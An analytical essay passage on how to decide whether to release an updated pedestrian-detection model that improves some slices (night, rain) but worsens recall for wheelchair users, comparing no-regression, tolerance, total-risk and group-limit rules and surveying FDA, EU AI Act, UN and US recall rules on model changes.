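The best argument for a rule that no slice may get worse is that the update helps some people and harms others. Pedestrians at night become safer, while wheelchair users are missed twice as often and nobody has asked whether they accept this. The rule also prevents developers from weighting the slices to favour the release they want. The release procedure of Zhang and colleagues becomes this rule if every tolerance is zero.

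In practice, the rule would block almost every update. With zero tolerance, a slice where performance has not changed passes a non-inferiority test at most 5% of the time. Two such slices with independent results would both pass at most 1 time in 400.

Whether an update passes also depends on how finely developers divide the data. The daytime, night and rain slices all improved, but together they contain 172 negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If developers divide those slices finely enough, some of the smaller ones will have got worse. Retraining an ImageNet network with a new random seed turned more than 6% of its answers from right to wrong, so a strict version of the rule would forbid even an update that changed only the seed.

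### Each slice may fall within a tolerance

Zhang and colleagues' release procedure blocks an update if any slice loses more than a tolerance declared before testing. This protects every slice from a large loss without blocking an update over a trivial one. Declaring the tolerance in advance matters because a team that has already seen a ten-point loss may find reasons to accept it.

The size of the tolerance is hard to justify. A tolerance of two points of recall is stricter for some slices than for others. The incumbent misses 10% of wheelchair users and 4% of daytime pedestrians, so a two-point drop allows 20% more misses for the first group and 50% more for the second. It is therefore worth stating each tolerance as a change in misses as well as in recall.

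The next step is to estimate the harm. In the invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle passes two wheelchair users a day, so a two-point loss in recall means 40 more misses a day. Most of these misses would do no harm, because the person is far away or another sensor detects them. If one miss in 100,000 led to a collision, that loss would add about one collision every seven years, and the candidate's ten-point loss would add about one every 16 months. The collision rate is a guess, and a real team would need evidence for it. But a regulator or a disability organisation can discuss a collision estimate more easily than a loss in recall points.

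An absolute requirement also limits the tolerance. A team that spends the incumbent's whole five-point margin on one release leaves nothing for later ones.

A team whose test set is too small to check its tolerance should collect more data rather than loosen the tolerance. By the earlier approximation for 20 slices, a test set with 200 wheelchair users can rule out only losses of about 12 points or more. A tolerance set to match that data would allow a loss larger than the one in the example.

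### Total risk must fall

The case for judging an update by its total effect is that fewer people get hurt. Rejecting the candidate to protect 20 people means missing 166 others, whose safety matters just as much.

A version of this rule, called positive risk balance, is common in automated driving. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper from a group of carmakers and suppliers, defines it as automated vehicles reducing the remaining risk in traffic, which includes having fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) finds it unclear how this goal relates to the white paper's definition of safety. It also objects that the white paper's definitions seem to give developers too much say in which risks are acceptable, although those definitions also mention legal and social criteria.

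Positive risk balance compares a vehicle with human drivers, not with its own previous version. An update could therefore make the vehicle worse on every slice and still pass, as long as the vehicle remained slightly safer than a human driver. The French railway principle GAMAB fits updates better because it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Since the requirement applies to overall safety, the risk from one hazard may rise if the risk from others falls by enough.

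*Risk Management Core* (2023) treats positive risk balance as one possible acceptance criterion, a test of whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. Regulators have adopted similar ideas. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The review finds it unclear how either regulation could account in practice for anything beyond net accident statistics. That uncertainty would extend to how risk is distributed.

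Supporters of the total-risk rule can argue that everyone gains in the long run, since a group made worse off by one update may benefit from the next. This argument holds only if different updates make different groups worse off. Rare slices have little influence on the training loss, so the same people could be made worse off repeatedly.

### No group may bear an unreasonable share

The fourth rule still requires total risk to fall, but adds a limit for each group. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that how to distribute the risks of driving is an ethical decision, and that it should take account of each road user's vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. Passengers choose to ride in an automated vehicle and benefit from the ride. A wheelchair user crossing the street did not choose that ride, does not benefit from it, and may be less able to get out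 of the way.

Railway engineering has a precedent for limiting the risk to each person. Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, a new transport system must not noticeably raise anyone's risk of death above the lowest natural rate for any age group. The usual limit is one death per 100,000 people per year, and benefits to other people do not justify exceeding it.

Limits on a group's share are harder to define than they look. One option is to compare each slice's miss rate with the average.

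| Slice | Incumbent's miss rate | Multiple of average | Candidate's miss rate | Multiple of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 4.0% | 0.6 | 3.5% | 0.7 |
| Night | 20.0% | 3.0 | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Rain | 15.0% | 2.2 | 14.0% | 2.7 |
| Wheelchair users | 10.0% | 1.5 | 20.0% | 3.8 |
| All | 6.7% | 1.0 | 5.2% | 1.0 |

The incumbent would pass a limit of 3.5 times the average miss rate and the candidate would fail it, but both would fail a limit of twice the average. The candidate misses fewer people in rain than the incumbent does, yet its ratio for rain is higher because the average miss rate fell by a larger proportion. A rule based on ratios can therefore penalise an update for improving other slices. A maximum miss rate for each slice avoids that problem.

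Comparing only the worst-off slices does not settle the matter either, because both models have a worst miss rate of 20%, the incumbent at night and the candidate for wheelchair users. Treating the two differently has to be justified by considerations such as vulnerability and choice. Some people can avoid walking at night, although a night-shift worker can't, and a wheelchair user has no way to avoid being in the affected slice.

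### How much would a missed wheelchair user have to count?

A total-risk rule does not have to count every miss equally. If a missed wheelchair user counts w times as much as any other missed pedestrian, the total falls as long as

20 × w < 166

which means that w must be less than 8.3. Someone who wants to block the update on this rule has to defend a weight above that.

Part of the weight could come from physical differences. Suppose a miss is twice as likely to end in a collision, because a wheelchair user cannot jump back, and the collision is twice as likely to be fatal. The weight is then 4, and the update still passes. To block it, the unfairness of the loss would have to multiply the weight by a further 2.1 or so. If night misses also counted double, because vehicles drive faster on empty roads, the break-even weight would rise to 14.3.

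The break-even weight of 8.3 is also imprecise. The test included only 200 wheelchair users, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 4 to 16 points, or 9 to 31 extra misses. Even if the gain of 166 were exact, the weight could range from about 5 to 19. And the calculation leaves out false positives, which can cause needless braking and rear-end collisions.

#### Test frequencies and road frequencies

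The calculation so far assumes that each slice makes up the same share of the pedestrians vehicles meet on the road as it does of those in the test set. Test sets often over-represent difficult cases on purpose, so developers should multiply each slice's change in miss rate by its share of pedestrians on the road. The table shows this calculation for 10,000 pedestrians in four invented settings.

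| Setting | Daytime | Night | Rain | Wheelchair users | Misses avoided | Misses added | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test set | 80% | 12% | 6% | 2% | 166 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Fewer people at night | 89% | 3% | 6% | 2% | 81 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Fewer wheelchair users | 81.5% | 12% | 6% | 0.5% | 167 | 5 | 33 |
| Daytime service near a hospital | 84% | 0% | 6% | 10% | 48 | 100 | 0.5 |

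Near the hospital, the candidate adds a net 52 misses, so it fails the total-risk rule even if every miss counts equally. Where fewer people are out at night, a weight of 4 roughly cancels the benefit. The same model can therefore pass in one service area and fail in another.

When wheelchair users are 0.5% of pedestrians, blocking the update requires a weight of 33. Yet in every row, the update doubles the chance that the detector misses a particular wheelchair user. A total-risk rule gives a group less protection simply because it is small, which is perhaps the best reason to add a limit for each group. The calculation also depends on how often each group appears on the road, which a company may not know for a group as small as wheelchair users.

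### Keeping the incumbent also exposes people

Withholding an update also carries risk, because the incumbent keeps missing people at night while the team works on a better repair. If the hypothetical fleet passes 100,000 pedestrians a day and 2% of them are wheelchair users, each day of delay leads to 1,660 misses that the candidate would have avoided and prevents 200 that it would have added. At one collision per 100,000 misses, a year of delay would lead to about six collisions and prevent fewer than one.

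Keeping the incumbent can also cause harm, because the company operates it. This weakens the argument that releasing the candidate causes new harm while keeping the incumbent only fails to prevent old harm. If one of the company's vehicles hits somebody at night because of a weakness the company knew how to fix, the company helped cause that harm.

The incumbent always satisfies Zhang and colleagues' constraints, because its difference from itself is zero on every slice. This makes it a convenient fallback, but a company that relies on it needs a separate reason to believe the incumbent's risk is acceptable.

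The argument for releasing an update that makes one slice worse is strongest when the only alternative is to keep the current model, but there are usually other options. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) notes that criteria for tolerable risk often include a level at which a hazard is acceptable only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, the company must ask whether it could avoid the loss at a reasonable cost, even if the update is better overall than the current model.

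For example, if mixing the two sets of weights gave 88% recall at night and 89% for wheelchair users, the mixture would avoid 96 misses at night and add only two among wheelchair users. Releasing the original candidate would then be hard to defend. Keeping the incumbent but limiting it to daytime driving would avoid the loss in recall for wheelchair users, though some passengers would travel at night with human drivers, who may be more dangerous.

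A company could also use different models in different places. *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5 Automated Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) describes a hypothetical fleet that crashes repeatedly in March snow in one region. If the company uses a single global model, it has to show that the repaired version is safe everywhere, whereas regional models let it update only the snowy region and leave vehicles elsewhere with their existing models. In the invented example, the company could keep the incumbent near the hospital and install the candidate in areas with more people out at night.

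This limits where a regression can occur but does not remove it. Wheelchair users in the updated region would still be worse off, and the company would have to maintain several models and switch between them reliably when a vehicle crosses a boundary. Madala and Do also offer little evidence that regions differ. They ran a detector on 100 images from two datasets, and in one image it missed pedestrians on a sheltered pavement, a feature absent from the other dataset's sample. Madala and Do recommend that if an updated model creates new hazards, developers ensure the resulting risk is reasonable and acceptable, but they do not specify which of the four rules to use.

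### What the law requires when a model changes

None of the main rules on changed models sets a general limit on how far performance on a slice may fall. US guidance on medical software comes closest, because it calls for manufacturers to state which subgroups they will test. Vehicle rules rely more on the manufacturer's own safety argument and on action after something goes wrong.

#### Medical devices in the United States

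A device maker normally needs FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency authorise a set of changes in advance. Congress explicitly provided for these plans in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 edition in August 2025.

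The 2024 edition divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol sets the acceptance criteria beforehand. If a retrained model fails them and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and does not install the change.

Several recommendations address the problem of slices directly:

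- The manufacturer should test for performance that the change might affect, even if the change was not meant to alter it.
- It should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which would help to catch losses that build up gradually.
- It should consider which high-risk subpopulations need testing.
- It should explain how it will check that a gain in one area, such as sensitivity, does not cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity.
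- After release, it should have a way to identify changes in performance among patient subpopulations.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the August 2025 edition still calls for checks that specifications outside the planned change do not degrade.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. The false-alarm rate must improve significantly, and sensitivity may fall below the original device's by no more than a declared non-inferiority margin. This example applies the tolerance rule to two measures instead of to groups of patients. The guidance leaves the size of the margin to the manufacturer and the agency.

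A similar plan for the invented detector might require a significant gain at night and allow a loss of at most two points on any other slice. The candidate would fail, under a rule the company had agreed to before anyone knew which slice would get worse.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Even an unexpected improvement can fall outside the plan. In another example, retraining improves an ultrasound assistant's performance in a subset of children, and the manufacturer wants to say so on the label. The plan did not mention this change, so the manufacturer needs to make a new submission.

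A manufacturer may repeat a failed test if an investigation finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. This is sensible after an equipment fault, but it could weaken the protection by giving a harmful update more chances to pass by luck. The guidance does include a question about how the manufacturer will prevent bias if it uses the same test data several times.

#### The EU AI Act

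The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. This is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications, which resembles the FDA's approach.

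The Act requires technical documentation to cover accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. But it sets no limit on how much accuracy for a group may fall between versions, and it is unclear whether pedestrians count as people "on whom" a company uses a detector.

Balachandran suggests that a record of each update audit, including the tolerance and the result for every slice, could serve as evidence of compliance with the Act's rules on logging and on monitoring after sale. The Act itself does not prescribe the audit's test or tolerance.

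Most of this does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Act requires the European Commission to take the technical requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but those requirements do not include the provisions on substantial modification.

#### UN vehicle regulations

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing updates. For each update, it must assess whether the change affects the vehicle's safe operation or any feature that authorities approved, and record that the update passed its verification tests. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. The regulation governs this process but does not specify which groups of road users the tests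 should cover.

A newer regulation covers automated driving itself. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) said the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The earliest that can happen is the end of January 2027.

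UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and must have audited safety management that covers a system's whole life. They must also monitor and report performance on the road. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the working group's co-chair explained that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

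This flexibility lets a manufacturer make slice-level results central to its safety case, and lets an authority ask for them. But the published summaries contain no requirement for such results and no rule for comparing a new version with the old one. The treatment of updates may still be changing, since a May 2026 working-group document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes "system updates and thresholds" among its topics.

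The United States does not belong to the agreement behind these regulations. It helped draft a parallel global technical regulation, and its representative said in January 2026 that the country intended to publish the draft for public comment.

#### US recall law

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a software update before release. The main control comes after release. If a manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a free remedy. A manufacturer that makes this determination itself must tell NHTSA within five working days.

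The law does not require results by slice, but a defect can concern a single kind of situation, as in Waymo's school-bus recall, regardless of how the fleet performs elsewhere. In a 1975 case against General Motors, a federal appeals court held that showing a defect requires more than a trivial number of failures, but that they need not be a large percentage of the total. An update that made the model worse only for wheelchair users could therefore lead to a recall even if it reduced collisions overall.

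Recall law applies equally to the model already in service, because a defect does not have to be new. If the company concluded that its detector's weakness at night created an unreasonable risk, it could not justify leaving the detector in service unchanged by arguing that the only available repair made another slice worse.
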